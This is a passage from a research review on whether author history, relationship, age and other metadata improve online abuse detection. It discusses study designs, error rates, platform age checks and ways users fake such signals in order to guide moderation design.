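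Studies that classify users instead of messages give some evidence that network information helps. Each user is a single item in such a study, so the same person can't be in both the training and the test data. *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* describes a graph model by Ribeiro and colleagues that beat decision trees by 15 points of F1 at finding hateful users. This comparison and a similar one by Ahmed and colleagues changed the type of model as well as the information, so the network information may explain only part of the improvement.

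A record can also describe an author without identifying them. "Moderators removed 4 of this account's last 20 posts" means the same thing for any account, so a model can learn how much such a history matters from some accounts and apply it to others. An account number is no help with accounts that were not in the training data. A list of an author's followers, or of all the words they use, can either describe the author or identify them. Randomly splitting tweets into training and test sets does not show which of these the model relies on, because the same author can appear in both sets.

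Two tests together would show whether an author's record helps or the model only learns to recognise authors. In the first, the researchers keep every test author out of the training data but give the model that author's earlier posts and penalties, as a platform could. In the second, the model trains on messages up to the end of June, for example, and classifies those from July, including messages by authors in the training data. Every input must have the value it had when the message arrived. The researchers should report results separately for authors who are in the training data and authors who are not, and also for authors with no previous violation, whose abuse the social model of Mosca and colleagues would miss.

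If the record improves detection only for known authors, the model is working as a list of offenders. This can still be useful, but a platform could get much of the same benefit by sending every post from a recently penalised account to a moderator, and a banned user could get a clean record by opening a new account. If the record also helps with new authors, the model has learned something general about how past behaviour predicts abuse. Comparing June with July, or with the following January, would also show how quickly a record loses its value. Chaudhry and Lease suggest giving old posts less weight, or none, so that people who have changed are not judged by their past.

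Chaudhry and Lease's split by author comes close to the first test, and it produced changes of +3.0, +1.3 and −0.7 points. However, the 20 timeline tweets were the latest at the time of download, so many were probably newer than the tweet under test. Chaudhry and Lease acknowledge that in practice the timeline tweets should be older. Mishra, Mosca, Casavantes and their colleagues do not report a test on later dates either.

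Researchers often lack the data for such tests, because many public datasets contain only texts and labels. When Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of a 2019 hate speech competition which tweets came from the same user, the organisers declined, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users. Even researchers who study only language need to know which tweets share an author, since there was data leakage in the text-only models too. Arango and colleagues ask dataset creators to disclose at least whether a large share of the messages comes from the same few people. Replacing each username with a random number would be more useful, because others could then split the data by author.

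## Can metadata replace reading the conversation, or add to it?

Unlike an account's record, which covers how its owner treats everyone, a conversation shows how two particular people treat each other. A classifier can use the conversation without reading the text, by counting the messages and timing the replies. Platforms still have this kind of metadata when encryption hides the text. When they also have the text, metadata are useful only if they add information that a model can't infer from it.

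### Detecting unsafe conversations without the words

For *Getting Meta* (2023), Ali, Razi and colleagues paid 172 people in the US, aged 13 to 21, to donate their private Instagram conversations. The participants labelled 17,786 of these conversations, marking 2,389 as unsafe because the exchange had made them or someone else uncomfortable. The labels therefore came from people who had taken part in the conversations, whereas in most of the studies described so far, outsiders had to guess how a message would feel to its recipient.

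The researchers trained classifiers on the unsafe conversations and an equal number of safe ones. The metadata classifier was a random forest with 11 inputs, including the number of people in the conversation, how many messages and images the participant had sent and received, how quickly each side replied, and the participant's relationship to the others. A neural network classified the text, and a third classifier used descriptions of the images.

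| Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Text | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Images | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| All three, by weighted vote | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Metadata did about as well as the text, and adding text and images raised accuracy by only 2 points. But the text classifier was a small network of a type older than BERT, trained on fewer than 3,000 conversations. A current language model might get much more out of the same messages.

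The classifiers also made different mistakes. In one 12-message conversation, a stranger kept asking a 19-year-old woman where she was staying and whether she had Snapchat. The metadata classifier flagged it, but the text classifier missed it because the language wasn't predatory. In a group chat between friends, the text classifier caught crude insults about gay people that the metadata classifier missed. The metadata classifier tended to fail on longer conversations with people the participant knew, so it has the same weakness as a relationship feature that lowers the scores of messages between friends.

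In a second experiment, the classifiers sorted unsafe conversations by type. The table gives F1.

| Type | Metadata | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Sexual messages | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Nudity or pornography | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Sale of illegal goods or services | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Metadata worked best for harassment, which tended to occur in short, one-sided conversations, nearly 70 percent of them with strangers. The weighted vote of all three classifiers reached only 0.79 on harassment, less than metadata alone. These scores are rough, since each test set had only 25 conversations of each type. The experiment also included no safe conversations, so it shows that metadata can distinguish harassment from other kinds of trouble, but not how well it distinguishes harassment from a harmless chat that trailed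 off.

### Metadata that depend on the victim's reaction

Response time was the most important input to the metadata classifier, with an importance score of 0.53, followed by the relationship at 0.11. Both would be harder for a platform to use than they were in the experiment.

A platform knows the response time only after the recipient has answered or has stayed silent for a while. Conversation length has the same problem, because participants often stopped replying when they felt uncomfortable. The classifier therefore partly detects the victim's reaction to the harm. That could help a platform decide when to ask users if they are all right, but it can't stop the first unwelcome message.

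Participants described the relationship while labelling their conversations, so a bad experience may have affected how they described the other person. Ali and colleagues suggest that a platform could infer the relationship from who follows whom, but they did not test this. They also don't mention keeping each participant's conversations together when they split the data, so the classifier could have gained from recognising participants' habits, such as how fast they usually reply.

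### How many warnings would be right?

On the balanced data, the metadata classifier flagged 87 percent of the unsafe conversations and 22 percent of the safe ones. The share of flagged conversations that are actually unsafe depends on how common unsafe conversations are. The table applies the two percentages to 1,000 conversations, first with the share of unsafe conversations in the donated data and then with an assumed share of 1 percent.

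| | 13.4% unsafe | 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations | 134 | 10 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 117 | 9 |
| Safe but flagged | 191 | 218 |
| Precision | 38% | 4% |

The lower base rate is probably closer to ordinary use, because the study only accepted people who had had at least two conversations that made them feel unsafe or uncomfortable. At that rate, 1 percent, about 24 of every 25 warnings from the metadata classifier would be false. Adding text and images would hardly change this. The combined classifier flagged 90 percent of the unsafe conversations and 20 percent of the safe ones, which gives a precision of 41 percent at the higher base rate and 4 percent at the lower one. For half of the metadata classifier's warnings to be right at the lower base rate, its false positive rate would have to fall from 22 percent to less than 0.9 percent.

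A platform could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but this would also lower recall, and the paper doesn't show by how much. Ali and colleagues repeated the test on the natural mix of conversations, but the results they report can't all be correct. For example, if accuracy was 95 percent, F1 on the safe conversations must have been at least 0.97, but they report 0.73.

The researchers argue that missing a dangerous conversation is worse than raising a false alarm, though they also warn that users ignore a tool that raises too many. One of their proposals would avoid much of this conflict by using metadata as a fast first filter. A slower classifier would then analyse the text and images of only the conversations that the filter selected. If 1 percent of conversations were unsafe, the filter would pass on 227 of every 1,000 and miss about one of the ten unsafe ones. The platform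 would still have to read the content of almost a quarter of its users' conversations, so metadata would reduce the reading but not replace it.

### How often does an earlier comment change the label?

Early research on public threads suggested that conversational context was almost useless. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (*Toxicity Detection*, 2020) asked two groups of crowdworkers to label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the preceding comment and the thread title. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2 percent. The researchers then trained several classifiers on a larger set and found no evidence that the preceding comment improved any of them.

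The figure of 5.2 percent understates how much context matters for toxic comments, because nearly all the comments were harmless either way. The group that saw the context labelled 16 comments as toxic, and the other group labelled 9 of those as harmless. So more than half of the toxic comments in this tiny sample were toxic only in context. The larger set had too few such cases for a classifier to learn from, since only 151 of the 10,000 comments that annotators labelled in context were toxic.

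*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* describes a larger comparison of 10,000 comments. The majority label was the same with and without context for 94.7 percent of them. This time, context mostly made comments seem less toxic. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic fell for 24 percent of comments and rose for 10 percent. Giving Perspective the preceding comment clearly reduced its errors only on comments where that share had shifted by at least 20 percentage points. This benefit is hard to see in an average over all comments, because most comments mean the same with or without the preceding one.

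Neither study provides much evidence about private conversations. The annotators didn't know the commenters and saw only one earlier comment. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed annotators more of the thread, they tended to ignore the context completely. Some labels probably also changed only because different people assigned them.

Context does not always improve a classifier and can make it worse. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, and others in which generic context made little difference or worsened results.

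In the study of target awareness by Alharthi and colleagues, adding the text of the tweet being answered to the text of the reply lowered F1 from 0.74 to 0.65 for logistic regression and from 0.84 to 0.73 for a random forest, and left it at 0.70 for BERT. The researchers conclude that context helps, but results improved only when they added further features, such as word counts and sentiment scores. Perspective had labelled the replies from their text alone, so the earlier tweet may have been little more than noise.

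Alharthi and colleagues also tested facts about the target's account, such as the number of followers. Used alone, these gave an F1 between 0.17 and 0.34, compared with about 0.3 for flagging every reply. But these facts describe only the target, so information about how the author and the target are connected could still be useful.

### Who said what in a game

Conversational context has helped more in online games, where messages are short and refer to what has just happened. In *ToxBuster*, Yang, Maricar and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on chat from the shooting game Rainbow Six Siege. F1 was 77.4 with only the line to be classified, 81.7 with the earlier chat added, and 83.3 with three kinds of metadata added as well. The metadata showed which player wrote each line, which team that player was on, and whether both teams could read the line.

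The player's number contributed the most, raising F1 to 82.4 by itself. Players are renumbered for each line, with the author always as player 0, so the model can't use the numbers to identify people across matches. It can use them to distinguish five angry lines from one player from five lines by different players, which it would otherwise have to infer. Metadata of this kind help because they make the conversation easier to follow.

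*Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Games* (Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used chat from Dota 2 and a Call of Duty game. An annotator labelled every message with the earlier chat in view and noted whether it would be toxic on its own. Half of the toxic messages in Dota 2 and 89 percent of those in Call of Duty were toxic only because of the earlier chat. The Call of Duty figure may be unusually high because the researchers chose matches with a lot of chat.

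The researchers first trained a small language model further on millions of unlabelled chat messages, hiding some of the words so that the model learned to predict them. This step is known as pretraining. One version had a marker before each message with the sender's player number and team, while another had plain separators. They then trained each version on labelled messages from 100 matches and tested it on 100 others. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of toxic and harmless messages that the model classifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.50.

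| Extra pretraining | Dota 2, author's messages only | Dota 2, all players' messages | Call of Duty, author's messages only | Call of Duty, all players' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Chat | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Chat with plain separators | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chat with player and team markers | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The best model for each game had used the markers in pretraining but received only the author's own messages when it classified. Every marker was then identical, so the markers gave no information about who was speaking. The metadata must have helped during pretraining, perhaps because the model learned how players address team-mates and opponents. If this holds up, a company could use metadata in training and run the finished classifier without it. The evidence is thin, however, because the advantage over plain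 separators was 2 points in both games, and scores varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs. Precision was also low, at 17 percent for the best Dota 2 model and 38 percent for the best Call of Duty model.

Adding the other players' messages usually made the results worse, whereas it had helped in Rainbow Six Siege. The amount of labelled data probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues trained on roughly 57,000 lines, while 100 Dota 2 matches contain about 3,000 lines. With so few examples, a model can't learn which of ten players' messages matter. Call of Duty players also talk by voice, so the written chat is only part of the conversation.

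Schurger-Foy and colleagues also tested whether a player's record alone could predict toxicity. Their best classifier scored each Call of Duty player's messages from other matches in the same week, and they used only the average score to predict whether the player's labelled messages were toxic. Balanced accuracy reached 74 percent, about as high as for the models that read the message. The classifier had not trained on messages by any of these players, so this is better evidence for the value of a record than most of the Twitter experiments provide. But some of the other matches may have taken place after the labelled message, and a live system would not have had those scores.

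### Teenagers' private messages

Reading the conversation should matter most in private messages, where people allude to things that outsiders don't know about. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* used 80,053 Instagram messages donated by 26 people aged 12 to 18, some of whom had risk factors for suicide. Annotators labelled 14,604 of the messages and could see the ten messages before each one. After the researchers excluded messages written by the donors, 7,528 remained, of which annotators had labelled only 41 as "harassment".

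Two annotators read each message, and a third settled disagreements. The first two gave the same label to 97.2 percent of the messages, but they would have agreed nearly as often by chance because almost all the messages were harmless. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.112. These two figures imply that both annotators saw harassment in only about one in 15 of the messages where at least one of them did. Most of the final "harassment" labels must therefore have depended on the third annotator.

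Annotators can work carefully and still disagree. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers labeled nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages with the thread in view. Many of their apparent disagreements were defensible readings of the same comment. An outsider who sees only ten messages between teenagers who know each other has even less chance of finding the one right reading.

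The researchers gave the language model Llama 4 Scout the 50 messages before the one to be classified. If the model labeled the message as harassment, they prompted it again to reconsider more cautiously, which cut false alarms from 156 to 109. They compared this system with the Detoxify model toxic-bert and with a vote of 30 classifiers trained on public posts. The test included 40 of the 41 harassing messages because the other one served as an example in the prompt.

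| Classifier | Harassing messages found (of 40) | False alarms (of 7,485) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout with earlier messages | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| Vote of 30 classifiers | 16 | 82 | 16% |
| Toxic-bert | 13 | 135 | 9% |

The language model wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the harmless messages, compared with the 22 percent of safe conversations that the Instagram metadata classifier flagged. More than four in five of the language model's warnings were still wrong, because harassment made up only about 0.5 percent of the messages.

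Its recall of 60 percent is based on 40 messages, so the true value could plausibly lie between 45 and 74 percent. The 60 percent figure is probably also too high, because the researchers revised their prompts dozens of times using the same messages they report results on.

The comparison doesn't show that the earlier messages helped, either, because Llama 4 Scout is much larger and newer than toxic-bert, and the researchers did not test it on the messages alone. Toxic-bert did worse when it received whole conversations, probably because it was trained on short, separate comments. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that three newer, medium-sized open models also became worse at picking out the harmful sentences in longer, mixed texts.

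Some of the messages the system missed seem to insult people outside the conversation, such as a remark that all of a girl's pictures were hideous. Information about the author and recipient would probably not have helped the system detect these. Knowing the author's relationship to the girl might have helped, but a platform would have to identify her first.

### Can a model tell friends from strangers?

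A language model may not need a relationship feature if it can infer the relationship from the conversation. For example, two people who use nicknames and complain about last night's dinner are probably not strangers. Researchers have recently begun to test how well models can make such inferences, though mostly with speech.

Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are They to Each Other?*, gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts of 607 conversations and asked whether the speakers already knew each other. The model was right 67.7 percent of the time. Always answering "yes" would have been right 72.7 percent of the time, because most pairs did know each other. The transcripts still gave the model some information, since its F1, averaged over the two answers, was 60.4, compared with about 42 for always answering "yes". In the best variant, three copies of the model competed and a judge picked the most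 convincing answer, which raised accuracy to 71.2 percent and average F1 to 62.5.

The model did much worse at naming the relationship. It was right for 42.6 percent of the pairs who knew each other, while always answering "friends" would have been right for 62 percent. It recognised only 2 percent of the relatives and about a quarter of the couples. Versions of the newer GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 mini, though models from late 2026 might do better.

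*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, telling friends from strangers in 20-second clips of conversation. The clips came from 96 pairs, half of whom had met before. Every pair discussed the same type of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic didn't reveal whether they knew each other. The best text-only model was right 56.2 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. People who read the same transcripts did no better than chance. With sound, the best model reached 66.7 percent, and a majority vote of human listeners reached 63.5 percent. Evidently, some of the difference between friends and strangers is in the voice, which text messages don't carry.

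The best text model also labelled most pairs as strangers. It correctly classified 92 percent of the strangers but only 21 percent of the pairs who had met before. A moderation model that made the same mistake would treat banter between friends as an exchange between strangers and flag too many jokes.

Written chats may reveal more about a relationship than these recordings, because they can run for months and friends mention shared plans and people they both know. A model can probably infer a good deal about the relationship from a long chat, but very little from a short one or from the first message between two accounts. A platform can look up whether the accounts follow each other in all of these cases.

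### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether a relationship feature still helps a classifier that already has the conversation as input. Radfar et al. and Jurgens et al. gave their models one message at a time. In *Words Like Knives*, the conversation helped all three models and adding a backstory improved only one further, but the conversations were simulated. Yang et al. found that adding metadata to the earlier chat raised F1 by 1.6 points, but they did not test the metadata without the chat.

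A direct test would train the same model four times on the same messages, using the message alone, the message with the conversation, the message with the relationship between author and recipient, and all three together. The AUC values below are invented.

| | Without relationship | With relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Message and earlier conversation | 0.88 | 0.89 |

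In this example, adding the relationship as an input gives a gain of 0.06 when the model is given only the message, but 0.01 when it is also given the conversation. So most of the useful information about the relationship was already in the text. If the second gain were 0.05, the model would be failing to infer the relationship or to use it.

The labels should come from the recipients, as in the study by Ali and colleagues, because an outsider who reads the conversation has to infer the relationship, much as the model does. As in a test of an author's record, the inputs should include only what the platform knew when the message arrived, and no pair of people should appear in both the training and the test data. Researchers should also report results separately for friends and strangers, and by the number of earlier messages, since information about the relationship probably helps most at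 the start of a conversation.

Researchers could test whether a model uses the relationship label by changing the label and leaving the text alone. If a long, affectionate chat gets the same toxicity score when the input describes the two people as strangers, the model is relying on the conversation. If the score jumps, the label is overriding the evidence in the conversation, which would be dangerous wherever the label is wrong.

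The experiment would need several hundred harmful messages, far more than the 40 in the test on teenagers' messages. Suppose that, for every 100 harmful messages, adding the relationship lets the model catch 10 it would have missed but makes it miss 5 it would have caught. Researchers would need about 470 harmful messages to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. At the rate in that test, 40 in 7,525, they would have to label about 88,000 messages, more than the 26 donors supplied in total. Asking participants to flag harmful messages themselves would shorten the search considerably. Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues flagged 828 messages as harassment. The researchers would then have to recalculate precision for the true base rate.

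## Where do these signals come from, and how often are they wrong?

In an experiment, researchers can try to give the classifier the correct age or relationship for every message. A platform has only what users have told it, what it has recorded and what its software has guessed, and some of that is wrong.

Suppose strangers and friends each send 100 ambiguous messages, of which 60 are toxic between strangers and 30 between friends. If the platform mislabels one in five relationships, the 100 messages it records as sent between strangers include 80 that really were, 48 of them toxic, and 20 sent between friends, 6 of them toxic. The observed toxicity rate is therefore 54 percent instead of 60. For messages recorded as sent between friends, it is 36 percent instead of 30.

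The gap between the groups shrinks from 30 points to 18. For groups of equal size with random errors,

observed gap = true gap × (1 − 2 × error rate)

so the label becomes useless when half the records are wrong. The table uses the odds rule to correct the score of a message that a text model rates at 50 percent.

| Recorded relationship | All records correct | One in five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 65% | 59% |
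| Friends | 34% | 41% |

If the platform has recorded two friends as strangers, the classifier scores a joke between them at 59 percent, so they would be better off without the relationship feature. The score would rise to 65 percent if the classifier was trained on more accurate records than the platform has, such as relationships that volunteers described for a study, because it would not have learned how often the platform's records are wrong.

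### Age

The easiest way to get a user's age is to ask for their birthdate when they sign up. Anyone can type a false one, and the British regulator Ofcom does not accept a stated age as an effective check. An identity document is much better evidence, but it can't show whether the person who passed the check is still the one using the account a month later.

Many platforms now estimate a user's age from their face. The user takes a photo or a short video, software checks that it shows a live person, and a neural network trained on faces of known age outputs an estimated age. The platform or an outside company runs the software, and neither has to keep the image afterwards.

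The US standards agency NIST runs the main independent test of software that estimates age from photos of faces. The August 2025 edition of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, first published in 2024) compared 33 algorithms on photos from US immigration offices. Depending on the algorithm, the software mistook between 1.9 percent and 52.2 percent of 17-year-olds for people aged 25 or older.

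Age-estimation errors also vary by sex and birthplace. One of the most accurate algorithms, from Regula, judged 7 percent of 17-year-old women born in East Africa to be 25 or older, but only 0.3 percent of their male counterparts. A much weaker algorithm made the same error for 6 percent of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe and 84 percent of those born in West Africa. These differences were shrinking among the newest algorithms in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The algorithms' ranking still depends on demographics, image resolution and the age threshold, Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

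Websites for adults can allow for these errors by, for example, asking anyone who looks younger than 25 for a document. With one of Yoti's algorithms, 1.6 percent of minors would pass this check without a document, and 9.2 percent of adults would have to show one. With a threshold of 31, 0.1 percent of minors would pass, but 21.6 percent of adults would need a document.

A safety margin doesn't help a service that sorts users into several age groups, because mistaking a child for an adult or an adult for a child can endanger children by putting them in contact with adults. The software also has to make finer distinctions. PPC Land's *Facial age estimation* reports that, according to Ofcom, far fewer tools can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can tell minors from adults. In an earlier round of NIST's test, the best algorithm placed 57 percent of 13- to 16-year-olds in the right age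 band, with an average error of 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

Platforms can also predict age from behaviour, such as what people search for, how long they have had an account and who they know. Since July 2025, Google has used machine learning to do this in the US and turn off personalised advertising for likely minors. Adults wrongly classified as minors can correct the error with a document or a selfie. Meta has a system that analyses height and bone structure in images, which it extended to Instagram in the EU and Brazil in May 2026. PPC Land, which describes both systems, gives no error rate for either.

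Behavioural estimates may be less useful to a toxicity classifier than their accuracy suggests. If a model infers from someone's writing that they are 14, and the classifier reads the same writing, the estimated age adds little information. An adult who imitates a teenager to win a child's trust could mislead both the model and the classifier.

### What Roblox does with a user's age

Roblox, a games platform popular with children, shows how a platform can use age without giving it to a classifier. Since January 2026 it has required an age check from everyone who wants to chat. The check sorts users into six groups, listed in *About Facial Age Estimation*: under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20, and 21 or over. By default, users can chat with their own group and the groups directly above and below it.

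Roblox uses both age and relationship to decide how strictly to filter a conversation. Users who have passed the age check and are at least 13 can add people they know as "Trusted Connections", including people outside the usual age range. For example, an 18-year-old can add a younger sibling who is at least 13, according to GamesBeat's *Roblox rolls out facial age checking technology for chat*. Users aged 13 to 17 can chat unfiltered only with these connections, according to a table published by Pro Game Guides.

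In these descriptions, age determines how the platform acts on a message's score. The classifier could give "shut up, idiot" the same score whoever sent it, while the platform blocks it in one chat and allows it in another. A company can change a rule like this quickly and explain it to parents. If age were an input to the classifier, the company would have to retrain the model and test what it had learned about each age group. A wrong age would do harm in both designs, but the mistake is much easier to trace when age only affects a rule.

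Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026) gives an average error in estimated age of 1.4 years for users under 18, from tests by a British certification body. An error of that size matters because the 13–15 group spans only three years. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, and the users' ages are spread evenly, about 45 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds would end up in the wrong group, including about 22 percent who would count as 16 or older and could chat with 18- to 20-year-olds. The same calculation with the average error of 1.88 years in NIST's test puts 55 percent of 13- to 16-year-olds in the right band, close to the 57 percent that NIST measured.

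Roblox users can appeal with an identity document, and parents can correct a child's age. But a 15-year-old who has gained access to older users' chats has little reason to appeal. Roblox also monitors behaviour for signs that someone is much older or younger than their recorded age, and in January it planned to make such users repeat the check. The announcement gives no error rate for this monitoring.

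Roblox extended its age-based account tiers worldwide in June 2026, as Bonk (2026) reports in *Roblox rolls out its new age-gated account tiers globally*. Two months later, Australia's online safety regulator found that Roblox still allowed adults to contact children, according to Moon (2026) in *Roblox vows to make changes after Australian regulator found yet more child safety lapses*.

### Relationship

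Relationship records seem to have no published error rates, and NIST has no equivalent test for friendship. Each kind of record also has its own typical mistakes.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can mistake for friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Follower links | The platform, and often anyone who views the profile | Fans, and people who follow someone to insult them |
| Contact list | The user's phone, and the platform if the user uploads the list | Landlords, plumbers and former partners |
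| Confirmed friends | The platform | Strangers whose requests the user accepted without much thought |
| Message frequency | The platform | Persistent harassment |
| The user's own label | The user, who may share it with a platform or researcher | A friendship that has ended, or a stranger who asked to be labelled as a friend |

One-way follower links are especially misleading. In the Twitter data that Radfar and colleagues collected, recipients had a median of 22,000 followers when only the author followed the recipient, compared with about 700 when the two followed each other. Most authors with one-way links were therefore probably following a public figure rather than a friend. Most of these authors' labelled tweets were toxic.

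Message frequency can be misleading unless the platform counts the messages each person sends separately, because Ziems and colleagues found one-sided mentions in harmful cases. A contact list is better evidence when each person has saved the other's number, but even that doesn't distinguish a close friend from a hated boss.

All of these records can also miss close relationships. Two sisters who talk every day may not follow each other on a platform that one of them uses only for work. The platform would record them as strangers, and the classifier would be more likely to flag their jokes.

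The user's own label is probably the most accurate, because the user knows things that logs don't record. It is also the hardest to collect, because few people want to sort hundreds of contacts into friends and acquaintances, and those who do may not update the list after an argument. A platform could ask only about the few contacts whose messages the text classifier often can't classify with confidence.

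### Gender, ethnicity and dialect

Platforms and researchers often have to guess a user's gender or ethnicity from a name, a photo or the person's writing. Names often don't reveal it, as Unsvåg and Gambäck found with gender, and many users don't give their real one. A profile photo may show a pet, a singer or the user's children.

The best-known tool for dialect is a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They matched tweets with a recorded location to US census figures on the ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood. The model learned from this data which words are typical of areas with many African-American residents, and it can estimate how much of a new tweet resembles the language of those areas.

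A dialect score describes the language of a tweet, not the ethnicity of its author. A Black lawyer who tweets in standard English gets a low score for African-American language, and a white teenager who copies rap lyrics may get a high one. A score computed from the message alone is a text feature and is the same for identical messages, so a program would need other posts by each author to tell the senders apart.

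Language models can infer much more from a person's posts. In *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 read Reddit users' comments and guessed traits such as age, sex, income and location. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. People who had studied the same profiles supplied the correct answers, so the figure applies only to traits that a careful reader could work out. Accuracy is probably much lower for someone who posts only about chess openings. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a platform today could probably do at least as well on similar profiles.

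A classifier can also pick up ethnicity without any explicit guess. People tend to connect with others like themselves, and Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model with access to the network can use this tendency to infer the context of a user's identity. They hoped this would help the model interpret words that mean different things in different communities, but it also means that a platform can't keep ethnicity out of a classifier by deleting one field. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that annotators told to consider an author's race often have to guess it, so wrong guesses can enter the labels as well as the inputs.

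### When users falsify the signals

The example with friends and strangers assumed random errors, but people who want to abuse others have a reason to make their metadata look harmless. Suppose the platform's records are all correct except that the strangers behind 20 of the 60 toxic messages have registered as friends. The observed rate of toxic messages is then 50 percent for strangers (40 of 80) and 42 percent for friends (50 of 120). The gap is 8 points, compared with 18 in the random case, even though half as many labels are wrong. The classifier also lowers the scores of those 20 messages, which are the most important ones to catch.

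A face check is harder to cheat than a typed birthdate, but users can get around it by buying an account that has already passed. CaraComp's *Roblox Age Verification Face* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face recognition, relays reports that such Roblox logins sold for about $4. NIST's test does not cover make-up, disguises or other attempts to fool the camera. When NIST ran six algorithms on one person's daily self-portraits over a decade, even the best algorithm's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years, PPC Land reports. If a platform allowed repeated attempts, a user near an age boundary could try again until the result suited them.

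Users can also get around checks that apply in only one country by using a VPN, software that can make them appear to be somewhere else. Daily VPN use in Britain more than doubled after age checks took effect in July 2025.

A banned user can get a clean record by opening a new account, so the platform should treat an empty record as missing information, not as evidence of good behaviour. This puts honest newcomers at a small disadvantage until they build up a history.

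Befriending the target first is the most dangerous form of evasion, because the victim helps to create the misleading record. An adult can chat politely with a teenager for two weeks, send a friend request and begin the abuse only after the teenager accepts. A classifier with a relationship feature would then give the adult's messages lower toxicity scores. A platform that relaxes its filters for confirmed friends may also block fewer of those messages. Even an accurate record of friend requests would not reveal the deception, because the teenager did accept.

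A platform can limit the damage by giving less weight to signals that are easy to fake. Following someone takes one click, so it shouldn't lower a message's score. A year-old mutual connection with messages in both directions takes much more effort to fake, and could lower the score for mild insults. It still shouldn't lower the score for threats or sexual messages to a child, because missing one of these is far more serious than flagging a harmless message. Signals that raise the score need less protection against fakes, because few abusers will try to look more suspicious than they are. Mass reporting is an exception, because a group can file false complaints to damage an innocent person's record.

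### Why outsiders can check so little

Radfar and colleagues could look up who followed whom for every tweet they collected because Twitter let outside programs request data for free. Twitter, now called X, ended free access in 2023. Researchers can still analyse the published data, but repeating the study on current messages would require paid access or the company's cooperation.

The change also affects older datasets, because many contain only tweet IDs and researchers have to use the same interface to retrieve the texts and author details. Tweets had been disappearing from these datasets for years as users deleted them and Twitter suspended accounts, which is why Chaudhry and Lease could find only six of Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets. The tweets that remain online are now expensive to collect in large numbers.

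Private platforms never offered this kind of access. Roblox can monitor chats because it does not encrypt them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), but outsiders can't compare its age estimates with users' real ages. NIST's results fill only part of the gap because they cover prototype algorithms on archived photos. A platform's error rate also depends on its cameras, its appeals process and how hard its users try to cheat.

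In data donation, researchers ask users, rather than the platform, for copies of the users' own data. Ali and colleagues built a secure website for this and received more than 4 million Instagram messages. The donors labelled their own conversations, which is a major advantage because earlier studies cited by Ali and colleagues found that researchers' labels agreed poorly with participants' own. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and this study accepted only people with at least 15 private conversations. A donated chat also doesn't show what age the platform had estimated for the other person or how the platform's classifier had scored the messages.

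Regulated access could provide that missing information. The EU's Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. In principle, a research team could request the recorded age and relationship and the classifier's score for a sample of messages, then compare these with later reports of abuse. But smaller services don't have to grant this access, and each request needs approval, so the Act doesn't replace the quick, open access that many of the Twitter studies relied on.

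Platforms could use a survey to measure how often their records of users' relationships are wrong. They could pick 1,000 pairs of users at random, ask both people in each pair how they know each other, and compare the answers with the recorded relationship. If everyone answered and one record in five was wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The people most likely to lie about a relationship would probably also lie in the survey, so a platform should look separately at pairs who give different answers.

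## Who is wrongly flagged more, or less, once metadata is added?

Even with accurate metadata, a platform can wrongly flag one group of users far more often than another. Classifiers that use only text already often flag harmless messages in African-American English (AAE), a dialect that many but not all African Americans use, and slurs that members of a targeted group use harmlessly among themselves. Information about the author might prevent some of these mistakes, but it can also cause new ones.

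### Dialect

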